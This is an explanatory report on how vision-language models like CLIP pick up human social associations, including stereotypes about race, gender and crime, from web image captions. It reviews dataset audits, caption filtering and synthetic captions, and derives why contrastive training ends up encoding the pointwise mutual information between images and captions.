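# Do vision-language models learn human social and cultural associations from captioned images?

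## What does it mean for a model to learn a cultural association from captions?

A vision-language model is a computer model trained to relate images and text. Some of these models score how well a sentence fits a picture, and others write text about a picture. Developers train them mostly on images from web pages, paired with the words that appeared with them. The trained models link kinds of people with occupations, character traits, crime and beauty, often in ways that match familiar human stereotypes. The existence of these links does not by itself show that the captions caused them.

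In *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of CLIP, a model OpenAI introduced in 2021, with short captions such as "a photo of a terrorist". They ranked the photographs in FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race and gender, by how closely the model matched each one to the caption. The hundred best matches for "terrorist" were mostly Middle Eastern men. In one version, faces labelled Middle Eastern matched the word an average of 1.05 standard deviations better than the other faces did. The photographs show little besides a face, so what the people in them are doing could not explain the ranking.

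The same test also found inoffensive links. "Attorney" matched white faces more closely than other faces (by 0.87 standard deviations), and "pianist" matched East Asian faces more closely (by 0.5). *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds that CLIP links ties, cars and tools with men. These are all associations, meaning that the model tends to rate one social group as a closer match than another to a word or trait, whether the link is offensive, harmless or even statistically accurate. The harmless cases matter in practice because if captions can teach a model that pianists are East Asian, the same process could teach it that terrorists are Middle Eastern, and the training procedure has no step that treats the two differently.

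### The pairs

An image-text pair is a picture and the text that came with it. On the web, the text is usually alt text, which a page's author attaches to an image in the page's code. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes its ordinary uses: it replaces an image that fails to load, screen readers read it aloud to blind users, and search engines use it to index pages. People therefore wrote it for these purposes, not to train models. Some alt text describes the image, such as "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen", an example from *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021). Another example from that paper states that a US president was the first to attend a sumo tournament in a certain arena, which no one could tell from the photograph. A third is a string of hashtags about jellyfish and star signs.

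A handful of large datasets recur throughout the research:

- **WebImageText** is the set of 400 million pairs on which OpenAI trained the original CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, assembled it by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query.
- **LAION-400M** is an open dataset of similar size, which Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, drew from the alt text in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.
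- **LAION-2B** is the English part of the later LAION-5B and holds 2.32 billion pairs.
- **WebLI** is Google's collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt texts in 109 languages.
- **Conceptual 12M** holds 12.4 million pairs, in which Changpinyo and colleagues replaced people's names with a placeholder.

OpenAI never released WebImageText, the dataset it used to train CLIP. As the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes, most attempts to reproduce or extend CLIP therefore use open datasets, especially the LAION family. Outside researchers can inspect LAION's captions but not CLIP's original ones, which limits what they can establish about the original model.

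The LAION datasets include only image-text pairs that OpenAI's CLIP scored as a close enough match. For LAION-5B, this filter removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidate pairs. If CLIP already matched certain faces too readily with certain words, the filter may have kept more pairs of that kind, and a model trained on LAION could then inherit associations from CLIP as well as from the people who wrote the captions.

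### Contrastive encoders

CLIP belongs to the first of the two types of model that matter here, the contrastive encoder. It consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Such a list is an embedding, and it works like an arrow pointing in some direction in a space that images and texts share. The model's measure of fit between image embedding *v* and text embedding *t* is the cosine of the angle between them:

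$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-text pairs. At each step, the training procedure adjusted both networks to raise the cosine for the true pairs and lower it for the mismatched combinations in the batch. The only training signal was which text had come with which picture, so the networks were given no separate definition of a nurse or a criminal.

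A trained encoder can sort images into categories for which it never received labelled examples, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The user writes each category as a caption ("a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat"), and the model computes the cosine between the image and every caption. A formula called the softmax then converts the cosines *s* into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

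Here *T* is a scaling constant that the model also learns. With this method, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, without using any of that test's 1.28 million labelled training images. But users can type any label, including "criminal", and because the probabilities must add up to one, the model will always spread them over the labels it is given, even if none of them fits the picture.

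Later encoders keep this design but change the training. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), also has two encoders but uses a different loss function and was trained on a mostly English part of WebLI. Its successor, described in *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), adds a captioning task and applies de-biasing techniques to the data. A result for the 2021 CLIP may therefore not carry over to a current encoder. Human-like associations do appear beyond that one model, though. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP models, with results leaning in the human direction in about 79% of cases.

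### Multimodal language models

The second type, the multimodal language model, answers in words. Developers usually build it from existing parts. In *PaLI*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) joined an image encoder to mT5, a language model already trained on multilingual text. The encoder turns an image into a sequence of "visual tokens", which the language model processes together with the words of the user's question. In the main phase of training, Chen and colleagues kept the image encoder fixed and adjusted only the language component. Other multimodal language models, such as LLaVA, take their image encoder directly from CLIP, so they start with any associations in CLIP's image embeddings.

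Developers then usually post-train the model, training it further on instructions with sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better. This can change what the model will say about a person in a photograph without necessarily changing how the encoder represents that person.

A multimodal language model could thus learn an association from at least three sources: the image-text pairs, the text its language model was trained on before it received any images, and post-training. It may also show an association in one kind of answer but not in another. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports a test of four such models, all now old. In crime-related scenarios, their answers showed no statistical difference between images of Black and white people. But when the models wrote freely about a person in a prison jumpsuit, only the picture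 of the Black man consistently led them to use words like "prisoner" and "criminal".

### Three meanings of "bias"

Research on these models uses the word "bias" for at least three different things. The first is unequal representation: some groups appear more often than others. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measure it as the largest gap between a group's actual share of the data and a chosen target share. The second is association, for which they give this definition:

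$$\max_{k,r}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=1]-\mathbb{E}[y_r\mid s_k=0]\,\bigr|$$

For each group *k* and attribute *r*, such as an occupation, researchers calculate the difference between how often the attribute occurs among members of the group and how often it occurs among everyone else. The largest difference across all groups and attributes is the dataset's association bias. Replacing *y* with the model's own scores gives the model's association bias, which researchers can compare with the dataset's.

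Unequal representation and gender association can occur independently, as two invented datasets show. Suppose the first has 1,000 pictures of men and 1,000 of women, and the word "pilot" appears in the captions of 60 of the men and 10 of the women. Representation is equal, but the word appears in 6% of the men's captions and 1% of the women's, an association of five percentage points. Balancing the number of men and women would not remove this association, because the numbers are already equal. Now suppose the second has 1,600 pictures of men and 400 of women, with "pilot" in 48 and 12 captions respectively. Women are badly underrepresented, but there is no association because the word appears in 3% of captions in both groups.

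The third meaning is unequal accuracy. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual fairness criteria, including equality of odds, which requires a classifier to have the same rates of true and false positives for every group. A model that recognised male pilots reliably but often missed female ones would fail this criterion.

A single result can involve more than one of these meanings. In *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger et al., 2021), CLIP classified photographs of people using a set of labels that included "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". It assigned one of those four labels to 14.4% of the photographs of Black people, compared with less than 8% for every other group. This result is both a failure of accuracy and an association between a group and degrading labels. This report focuses on association and discusses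 representation and accuracy only where they help explain it.

### The precedent in text

The idea that a model could pick up cultural associations from ordinary human writing is older than CLIP. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2016, published in *Science* in 2017), Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan studied word embeddings, which represent each word by a vector computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Psychologists have long used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. Caliskan and colleagues replaced reaction times with the closeness of word vectors and found the same patterns. Flowers were closer than insects to pleasant words, European-American names were closer than African-American names to pleasant words, and male names were closer than female names to career words.

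They sorted these associations into the morally neutral, the problematic and the "simply veridical", meaning those that reflect facts about the world. One of the three wrote a post about the draft for Princeton CITP, *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines trained on language*, which gives an example of the last kind: for 50 occupations, how close the occupation's name was to feminine words predicted the percentage of US workers in it who were women. According to the post, algorithms have no good way to tell the three kinds apart.

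The conclusion doesn't carry straight over to captions. A word embedding of this sort learns only from text, so its associations almost certainly come from that text. Even so, identifying which parts of a corpus were responsible took further work, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) developed a method for doing so. A vision-language model learns from pictures as well as words, and often contains a language model with its own earlier training. A resemblance between its associations and human ones therefore doesn't show which source they came from.

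### Data transmission and its rivals

Data transmission is the claim that a model has an association because the image-text pairs it was trained on contained that association. This means that if the pairs had differed in the relevant respect, with everything else the same, the association would have differed too. The claim can hold to different degrees, since changing the pairs might remove the association or only weaken it.

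The "terrorist" case shows how much evidence this requires. Hamidieh and colleagues looked for a source in the captions of LAION-400M, but they only counted gendered pronouns beside the names of occupations ("nurse", for example, came with a female pronoun 69% of the time), which doesn't test the association with Middle Eastern men. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, later labelled the people in the pictures and found that those perceived as Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. This makes it plausible that the association came from the training data, but does not establish it. When Girrbach and colleagues tried to relate the captions to the models' associations, their results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions accompanied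 people who were not white.

To test directly whether a model learned an association from its image-caption pairs, researchers can change the pairs and retrain the model, as Alabdulmohsin and colleagues did with data from WebLI. If the association persists, it may still have come from the pairs through proxies, which are features correlated with a group that can carry an association after the direct link is removed. In their example, a model might still link pilots with men after the two are no longer correlated in the data, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other pairs.

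There are four rival explanations, and more than one of them may hold for the same model:

- **Images alone.** The photographs may contain the regularity without any help from captions, as when men and cars appear in the same pictures; earlier researchers found human-like associations even in models that learned from images only.
- **The language model.** A multimodal language model may have acquired the association from text before it ever received an image.
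- **Post-training.** Instructions and preference judgements may have created an association, or strengthened, hidden or removed one that was there before.
- **Faulty measurement.** The association may be partly a product of the test, through its choice of photographs, words or labels.

A 2021 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues shows that the last of these is a serious possibility. Their labels also included "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and CLIP assigned one of these three to 16.5% of the photographs of men and 9.8% of those of women. By race, the rate was highest for white people, at 24.9%, compared with 16.4% for Black people. Common stereotypes about crime in the United States would suggest a different order. CLIP also gave 29.5% of people aged 10 to 19 a crime-related or non-human label. When Agarwal and colleagues added just the label "child" and ran the same model on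 the same photographs, that figure fell to 14.7%.

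## What do web captions say about different kinds of people?

A stereotype can enter an image-text pair at four points: when someone takes a photograph, when someone decides to publish it, when the caption's writer chooses what to mention, and when the writer adds something the picture does not show. The last poses the greatest risk to accuracy, but a collection can be lopsided even if every caption is true. If news sites publish many photographs of armed men in Iraq and few of Iraqi dentists, the collection will pair Middle Eastern faces with weapons far more often than the two appear together in daily life in the region.

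### What writers leave out

People seldom write down what their readers can take for granted. As a result, how often something appears in text can differ greatly from how often it happens, a gap known as reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, give the example that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". They trace this habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which include giving as much information as the occasion requires and no more. Someone posting a picture from a stadium writes "at the game today!" without saying how many people are in it. They estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION-2B describe a spatial relation visible in the image, and 1.7% give a visible count. Collecting more captions does not help, because people keep writing them the same way.

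Kamath and colleagues were studying counting and spatial reasoning, but the same habit affects how people describe one another. Writers tend to mention a person's group when it strikes them as unusual. Flickr30K, for example, contains over 30,000 photographs, each with five descriptions written by crowdworkers. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, Van Miltenburg (2016) sorted the 697 pictures whose descriptions contained the word "baby" and found 504 white babies, 66 Asian and 36 black. A search for phrases such as "white baby" or "Asian baby" showed that the descriptions mentioned ethnicity for five of the white babies (about 1%), three of the Asian babies (about 5%) and four of the black babies (about 11%). The counts are tiny, but they suggest that the writers treated white as the default.

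Occupations work in a similar way, as in "female surgeon" and "male nurse". If writers put "nurse" under pictures of women and "male nurse" under pictures of men, "nurse" on its own appears mainly with women. But someone who counted only the words would find "male" beside "nurse" more often than "female" and might conclude that most nurses are men. Words for race can also describe things other than people. "Black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) inspected captions containing "black" or "white" in a similar dataset and found that most were about clothing. An audit of captions therefore also needs to check who is in the pictures.

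### What writers add

Some Flickr30K descriptions include details that the workers who wrote them could not see, although the dataset's creators assumed otherwise. Van Miltenburg's main counterexample is a photograph of a bald man with crossed arms facing a young blond woman. Four of the five descriptions go beyond the picture. One describes her as a worker whose boss is scolding her, and another says a manager is talking to an employee about job performance, though nothing visible shows who manages whom.

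Van Miltenburg sorted such guesses into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relationship and occupation. For instance, writers called dark-skinned people African-American wherever the picture was taken, and assumed that older people near children were their parents. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017) reports similar guesses in Dutch and German. Collecting several descriptions of each image does not solve the problem if most writers share the assumption.

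These findings apply only partly to the web. The crowdworkers knew nothing about the people in the photographs, but whoever writes a company's web page usually knows who the manager is, so guesswork may matter less there than the choice of whom to photograph and publish. Web authors also have motives that crowdworkers lack. Hong and colleagues note that many write alt text to improve a page's search ranking, which gives them a reason to use the words that people search for.

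### Who appears in LAION-400M

The 2025 audit by Girrbach and colleagues is the fullest record of which people appear beside which words. They ran an object detector over the 376 million images they could download and discarded detections less than 30 pixels on a side, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes, each meant to contain one person, in 107.5 million images.

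To label the boxes, they first had three multimodal language models judge the perceived gender of the people in 3 million of them. They kept a sample on which the models agreed (for boxes with both men and women, agreement between two was sometimes enough) and used it to train a classifier based on SigLIP, which then labelled the full set. For race and ethnicity, they also searched the captions for country names or ethnic terms to find candidate images, and kept a box only if all three models agreed with one another and with the caption.

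Two annotators then checked 648 of the results. Their agreement with the classifier, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.638, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier therefore came close to human consistency, but people often disagree about a stranger's race. The check found no confusion between men and women, although the classifier sometimes chose a gender when the annotators thought the picture was unclear.

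About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group, while more than half have no clear racial or ethnic label. More captions mention China than any other country, but fewer than a quarter of those images show a person, compared with 36% of the images whose captions mention the United States. Girrbach and colleagues applied the same tools to Conceptual 12M and found a broadly similar mix of people.

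### Crime words, sentiment and topics

The audit then turned to 63 words related to crime, including "thief", "terrorist", "arrest" and "corruption". For each group *g*, Girrbach and colleagues compared its share of the images captioned with such a word with its usual share:

$$\Delta_g=\frac{P(g\mid\text{crime word})}{P(g)}-1$$

If a group made up 2% of the people in the dataset but 6% of those mentioned alongside crime words, its change would be +200%. The change for men was +57%. The table gives the figures for race and ethnicity, along with some of the topics most closely associated with each group.

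| Perceived group | Change beside crime words | Topics tied to men | Topics tied to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | +206% | Islam, weapons, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
| Black | +51% | basketball, football, assault or injury | gymnastics, poverty and hunger, beauty |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | Buddhism, martial arts, labour | markets, fruit and vegetables, natural medicine |
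| Latino | +19% | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, football or rugby | culture, nutrition, women's rights |
| South Asian | +13% | kabaddi, cricket, Bollywood | Indian religions, traditional music, Bollywood |
| East Asian | −22% | comics, video games, martial arts | comics, Chinese culture, school |
| White | −22% | men's health, ice hockey, management | beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

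Each change is relative to the group's own baseline. The dataset has so many white people that they would still be the largest group in images captioned with crime words, even after a 22% fall. But the figures imply that captions of people perceived as Middle Eastern contain a crime word about four times as often as captions of people perceived as white (3.06 divided by 0.78).

However, a crime word in a caption does not mean that the person pictured is a criminal. A caption with "arrest" or "prosecution" may accompany a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and the list of crime words includes "battery", which more often refers to a power source. The audit also does not separate the four points at which a stereotype can enter, so the Middle Eastern figure could reflect what news organisations cover, how they word their captions, or both.

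The captions also varied in tone. Girrbach and colleagues scored them with VADER, a tool that rates text by fixed rules, and left out neutral captions. Of the rest, 33% of captions for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The highest rate for any racial or ethnic group was 40%, for people perceived as Middle Eastern.

The topics have a different origin. They come from new descriptions of each person that InternVL3, a multimodal language model, wrote from the images, so they reflect what the pictures show (as that model sees it) and not what web authors wrote. Girrbach and colleagues broke these descriptions down into recurring features and matched the features to a list of 2,392 topics. They ranked the topics for each group *i* by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often the group and a topic *t* occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

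$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,t)=\log\frac{P(i,t)}{P(i)\,P(t)}$$

The method sometimes makes mistakes. It linked Southeast Asian people to the programming language Java, apparently because of the island, and Black women to volcanic eruptions for no clear reason. Even so, the list shows how captions can tie a group to a narrow set of topics without being hostile. Middle Eastern men appear with weapons, while the topics for white people include everyday matters such as ageing and pregnancy.

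### What the labels may distort

Labelling 200 million boxes by hand was not feasible, but automatic labelling introduces errors. The race classifier was trained on people whose captions suggested an origin that three models could also identify. Only 2.7% of Latino candidates passed this test, compared with 33.5% of Black candidates. The classifier may therefore have learned to associate the Latino category with a narrow, stereotypical appearance.

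This makes some of the findings partly circular. If a headscarf helps the classifier to label a woman Middle Eastern, a link between Middle Eastern women and Islam will follow almost automatically. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that regional topics are expected for this kind of reason. The crime figures are less affected by this problem, since crime words were not used to choose the labels. But a desert or a military uniform in the background could still lead the classifier to label an ambiguous face Middle Eastern, and such pictures may also be more likely to have violent captions.

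Other errors probably make the differences look smaller than they are, because random mistakes mix the groups together. The classifier also labeled white people "unclear" more often than others, which suggests their true share is above 28%. The gender labels record only whether the models classified someone as looking like a man or a woman, so the audit provides no information about non-binary people.

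### Sexual and hateful captions

Earlier audits searched only the text, which takes less work and can reveal material that averages hide. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) searched LAION-400M for three words and counted how many of the matching image-caption pairs also had a sexual term in the caption or the image's web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin), 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "Nun". The list of sexual terms included "hot" and "adult", so some of these matches were probably innocent. The dataset's own safety label was no more reliable, since it marked 79% of the flagged "Desi" pairs as unlikely to be unsafe.

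Reporting bias may explain part of this. Someone captioning a photograph on a family website has little reason to write "Latina", whereas a pornographic site can use the word to attract searches. The 28.2% therefore applies to captions that contain the word, not to pictures of Latina women in general, but those captions are the ones a model learns the word from.

Hateful text is much rarer. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, ran an automatic hate-speech detector on 3.2 million captions sampled from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B. It flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M sample and 0.344% of the LAION-2B sample as hateful, targeted or aggressive. The researchers suggest that LAION-2B may have drawn on lower-quality parts of the web, or that its looser filter let more through. The detector is imprecise. For example, it gave a high score to a political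 headline about taxes and illegal immigrants. It also does not assess the images, and some captions about sexual violence against women accompanied harmless ones.

The 2025 audit used the same detector on all the captions it could match to people. It found more hateful text in captions of women than in captions of men, even though the captions of women were more positive on average. Some of that gap is expected, because the detector was designed to find hatred of women. About one caption in 300 is openly hostile, which is too few to account for most of the links between groups and words in these datasets, so most of those links must come from ordinary captions.

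### What filtering removes

Hong and colleagues tested how filtering by CLIP score, the method used to build the LAION datasets, changes the mix of people represented in the data. They took 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the unfiltered web data used in the DataComp benchmark, and kept the 30% with the highest scores, as the benchmark's creators had done.

The filter widened the gap between the number of images of men and of women. Among images in which a commercial tool found exactly one face, there were 142 of men for every 100 of women before filtering and 164 afterwards. The filter was more likely to remove images of older women than of men the same age, but among young people it was more likely to remove images of men. Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" passed less often than those with other identity terms. Text in most non-Western languages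 also passed less often than text in Western ones, which is unsurprising for a filter trained mainly on English.

Race did not follow the same pattern. Hong and colleagues grouped faces by how close their CLIP embeddings were to those of photographs of people who had stated their race. Images grouped with Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, white and Asian ones, so the filter does not simply remove whichever group is smallest.

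Filtering can change associations as well as numbers. Captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often when they also contained words for men, and captions with "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also contained words for women. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) cites related evidence from 2023 that CLIPScore, a CLIP-based measure of caption quality, may reward gendered wording even where it is inappropriate.

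Hong and colleagues caution that the differences do not prove that CLIP reacts to the groups themselves. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careful alt text, in which case even a fair filter would pass more of their images. Pass rates also varied by source, with stock-photo sites 20 percentage points above the next category. Stock photographers stage scenes to illustrate ideas such as "business meeting", so a filter that favours their work may also favour images that cast people in conventional roles.

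### Captions written by models

Many developers now replace or supplement alt text with synthetic captions, which a model writes from the image. *i1* (2026), a published recipe for training image generators, uses five captions per image from a single multimodal language model. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes using an in-house model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos to write captions, and a second language model to rewrite them. Synthetic captions leave out web authors' search terms and insults but introduce the captioning model's biases about people. Five captions from one model are also more likely to repeat the same bias than five captions from different people.

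*From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares human captions of photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, with three sets of captions for the same photographs that models had enriched with more detail. In one example, people had written that a girl was sitting at a table with sandwiches and milk. The enriched caption added a man on a couch and suggested a family meal, but the picture showed no man.

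The main measure of stereotyping was how much better a classifier could learn to tell a person's gender from the enriched captions than from the human ones. The score was 17.4 for the longest captions, which averaged 166 words or word fragments, and 1.2 for the shortest, which averaged 17. Human captions score zero only because they are the baseline, so they may still contain stereotypes. Longer captions also give a classifier more details to use, whether or not those details are stereotyped. Outright mistakes are easier to interpret, and the enriched captions gave the wrong gender in 1.4% to 3.2% of cases. A captioning model trained further on each set of captions generally reproduced that set's faults and often made them worse.

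COCO's human captions are cleaner than web alt text, however, so the experiment does not show whether synthetic captions are better or worse than the alt text they replace. InternVL3's descriptions for the LAION-400M audit offer a rough comparison. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of them contained a crime word, and the rate for people perceived as Middle Eastern was twice that for white people, compared with about four times in the original alt text. The instructions to give objective detail about one person probably helped. The remaining gap could come from the model or from the photographs, many of which show armed conflict.

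Newer captioning models still describe things that are not in the picture. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) gave 22 open models and human writers the same pictures of scenes without people. The models mentioned a person in 48.8% of their captions, and the human writers did so in 12.5%. The models made this error most with objects that people use, such as tools and tableware, which they tended to describe as part of someone's activity. The count includes any mention of a person, so it measures how often models guess that someone is present, not whether the guesses follow stereotypes. Further training on about 5,800 pairs of better and worse captions brought the models close to the human rate, which suggests that developers can correct the error if they look for it.

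*TextTeacher* (2026), which presents a way of using captions to train image models, warns that biases in a captioning model's training data could pass through its captions into the next model and be difficult to trace. An audit of alt text would miss these biases because the captions that carried them were never on the web.

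## How does training turn co-occurrence into an association?

Training adjusts a contrastive encoder's image and text networks in small steps, one batch of image-caption pairs at a time. Any link between a group of people and a word must build up through these steps, because the encoder doesn't store the captions or a tally of which words appeared with which people.

### One batch, step by step

CLIP's training procedure begins each step by turning the 32,768 images and 32,768 texts of a batch into embeddings. It then computes the cosine between every image and every text, which gives a table of just over a billion cosines. Only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to true pairs. Dividing each cosine by the temperature *T*, the scaling constant in the softmax formula, gives a score for image *i* and text *j*:

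$$z_{ij}=\frac{\cos(v_i,t_j)}{T}$$

The loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a batch of *N* pairs it is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{z_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{z_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the softmax probability of an image's own caption among all the captions in the batch. The second is the softmax probability of a caption's own image among all the images in the batch. The loss falls as these probabilities rise.

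Suppose a batch holds only four pairs. One image shows a woman in a hospital uniform, and the current scores give her own caption, "nurse at work", a probability of 0.50. The other three captions get 0.35 ("doctor on the ward"), 0.10 ("airline pilot") and 0.05 ("red bicycle"). The slope of the first part of the loss with respect to each score is that caption's probability, minus one for the true caption. The step therefore pushes the "nurse" score up with a weight of 0.50 and pushes the others down with weights of 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The "doctor" caption gets most of the downward push because it had the highest probability of the other three, and this happens even if the woman is a doctor. The method assumes that a caption from one pair does not fit the image from another, which *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* describes as noisy and imperfect.

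A single training step changes very little, but the changes accumulate over hundreds of millions of pairs. Training raises the similarity score between a caption containing "nurse" and a picture of a woman when the two are paired, and lowers it when the caption belongs to another image in the same batch. The increases depend on how often "nurse" accompanies pictures of women, the decreases depend on how common "nurse" is overall, and the scores settle where the two balance.

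### Where the scores settle

A short derivation gives the balance point. Take an image *x* and *N* captions. One of them is the true caption, so it comes from *p*(*t*|*x*), the distribution of captions that accompany images like *x*. The others come from *p*(*t*), the distribution of all captions. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption *j* is the true one is

$$\frac{r(x,t_j)}{\sum_k r(x,t_k)},\qquad r(x,t)=\frac{p(t\mid x)}{p(t)}$$

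The model's probability has the same form, with *e* raised to the score in place of *r*. The average loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, which requires the exponential of the score to be proportional to *r*. Taking logarithms shows that the ideal score is log *r*(*x*,*t*) plus a term that may depend on the image but not on the caption.

The second half of the loss, which compares images for a fixed caption, leads to the logarithm of *p*(*x*|*t*)/*p*(*x*) plus a term that may depend on the caption but not on the image. The two ratios are equal, because each is *p*(*x*,*t*) divided by *p*(*x*)*p*(*t*). The two leftover terms must then be equal as well, for every image and every caption, so they can only be a single constant *C*:

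$$z^{*}(x,t)=\log\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+C$$

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the image and the text, the measure the LAION-400M audit used to rank topics. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's loss. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) tests it on artificial data with known ratios. Points from 8 or 16 clusters served as images, the clusters' labels served as captions, and the encoders were very small. With CLIP's loss, the learned ratios matched the true ones almost perfectly in all ten settings tested.

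In the earlier invented dataset, "pilot" appears in 6% of men's captions and 1% of women's, with equal numbers of each, so its overall rate is 3.5%. The PMI is ln(6/3.5), or 0.54, for men and ln(1/3.5), or −1.25, for women. An ideal encoder that could see only a person's gender would therefore score "pilot" 1.79 higher for a man than for a woman. In the second invented dataset, men outnumber women four to one, but "pilot" appears in 3% of captions for both. The PMI is zero for each group, so the encoder would score them equally, because group size cancels out and only over-representation relative to chance affects the score.

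### SigLIP and captioning models

SigLIP's training replaces the softmax with a separate yes-or-no question for every cell of the table. Its loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-y_{ij}(z_{ij}+b)}}$$

where *y* is 1 for a true pair and −1 for any other, and *b* is a constant that the model learns. Uchiyama and colleagues show that the ideal value of *z* + *b* is the PMI minus the logarithm of the number of wrong captions for each right one. In a batch of 32,768 pairs that logarithm is about 10.4, which is close to the value of −10 at which SigLIP's developers start *b*. The constant absorbs the rarity of true pairs, so the ideal difference between two images' scores for the same caption is the same as in CLIP. Switching from one loss to the other therefore gives no reason to expect weaker associations. Training may not reach the ideal, though. In the artificial test,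 the sigmoid loss recovered the true ratios well in some settings and very poorly in others, with the share of variance explained (R²) ranging from 0.09 to 0.99.

A model that writes captions learns a closely related quantity. It produces a caption one word (or word fragment) at a time, and the probability of the whole is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

$$\log p(t\mid x)=\sum_{k}\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1},x)$$

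Captioning models are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probabilities for the words that came next. This kind of loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities, provided the model is flexible enough to represent them (*Calibrating conditional risk*, 2026). If 6% of the captions for a set of similar pictures say "pilot", the ideal captioner gives "pilot" a probability of 6% for such a picture.

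The captioner thus learns *p*(*t*|*x*), while CLIP learns *p*(*t*|*x*) divided by *p*(*t*). *MASS* (2025) divides a captioner's probability for a text by the text's general probability, which gives the PMI. Since *p*(*t*) does not depend on the image, an ideal captioner and an ideal contrastive encoder would rank a set of images in the same order for any given caption.

Real captioners, too, can give probabilities that do not match the true frequencies. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023) points out that this can happen even with the best model in a limited class. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) raises the more specific possibility that captioners score common texts too highly.

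Researchers have chosen between the two methods mostly on efficiency. Radford and colleagues first trained CLIP to predict captions word by word, but gave this up because the model learned too slowly. In *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too*, Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues (2023) matched data, computing power and model size across the two methods and found that captioning produced image encoders about as good at classification as contrastive training did.

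### A worked example with crime words

In the audit of LAION-400M, the changes beside crime words were +206% for people perceived as Middle Eastern and −22% for people perceived as white, which are ratios of 3.06 and 0.78 to each group's usual share. The natural logarithm of such a ratio is the PMI between the group and the crime words. The gap between the two groups is

$$\ln 3.06-\ln 0.78=\ln\frac{3.06}{0.78}\approx 1.37$$

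This is a gap in scores, and a score is a cosine divided by the temperature. Radford and colleagues let CLIP learn its temperature but kept it from falling below 0.01, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that it ended training at 0.01. Multiplying 1.37 by 0.01 gives a cosine difference of about 0.014. The same calculation for people perceived as Black, whose ratio was 1.51, gives a difference from white people of about 0.007.

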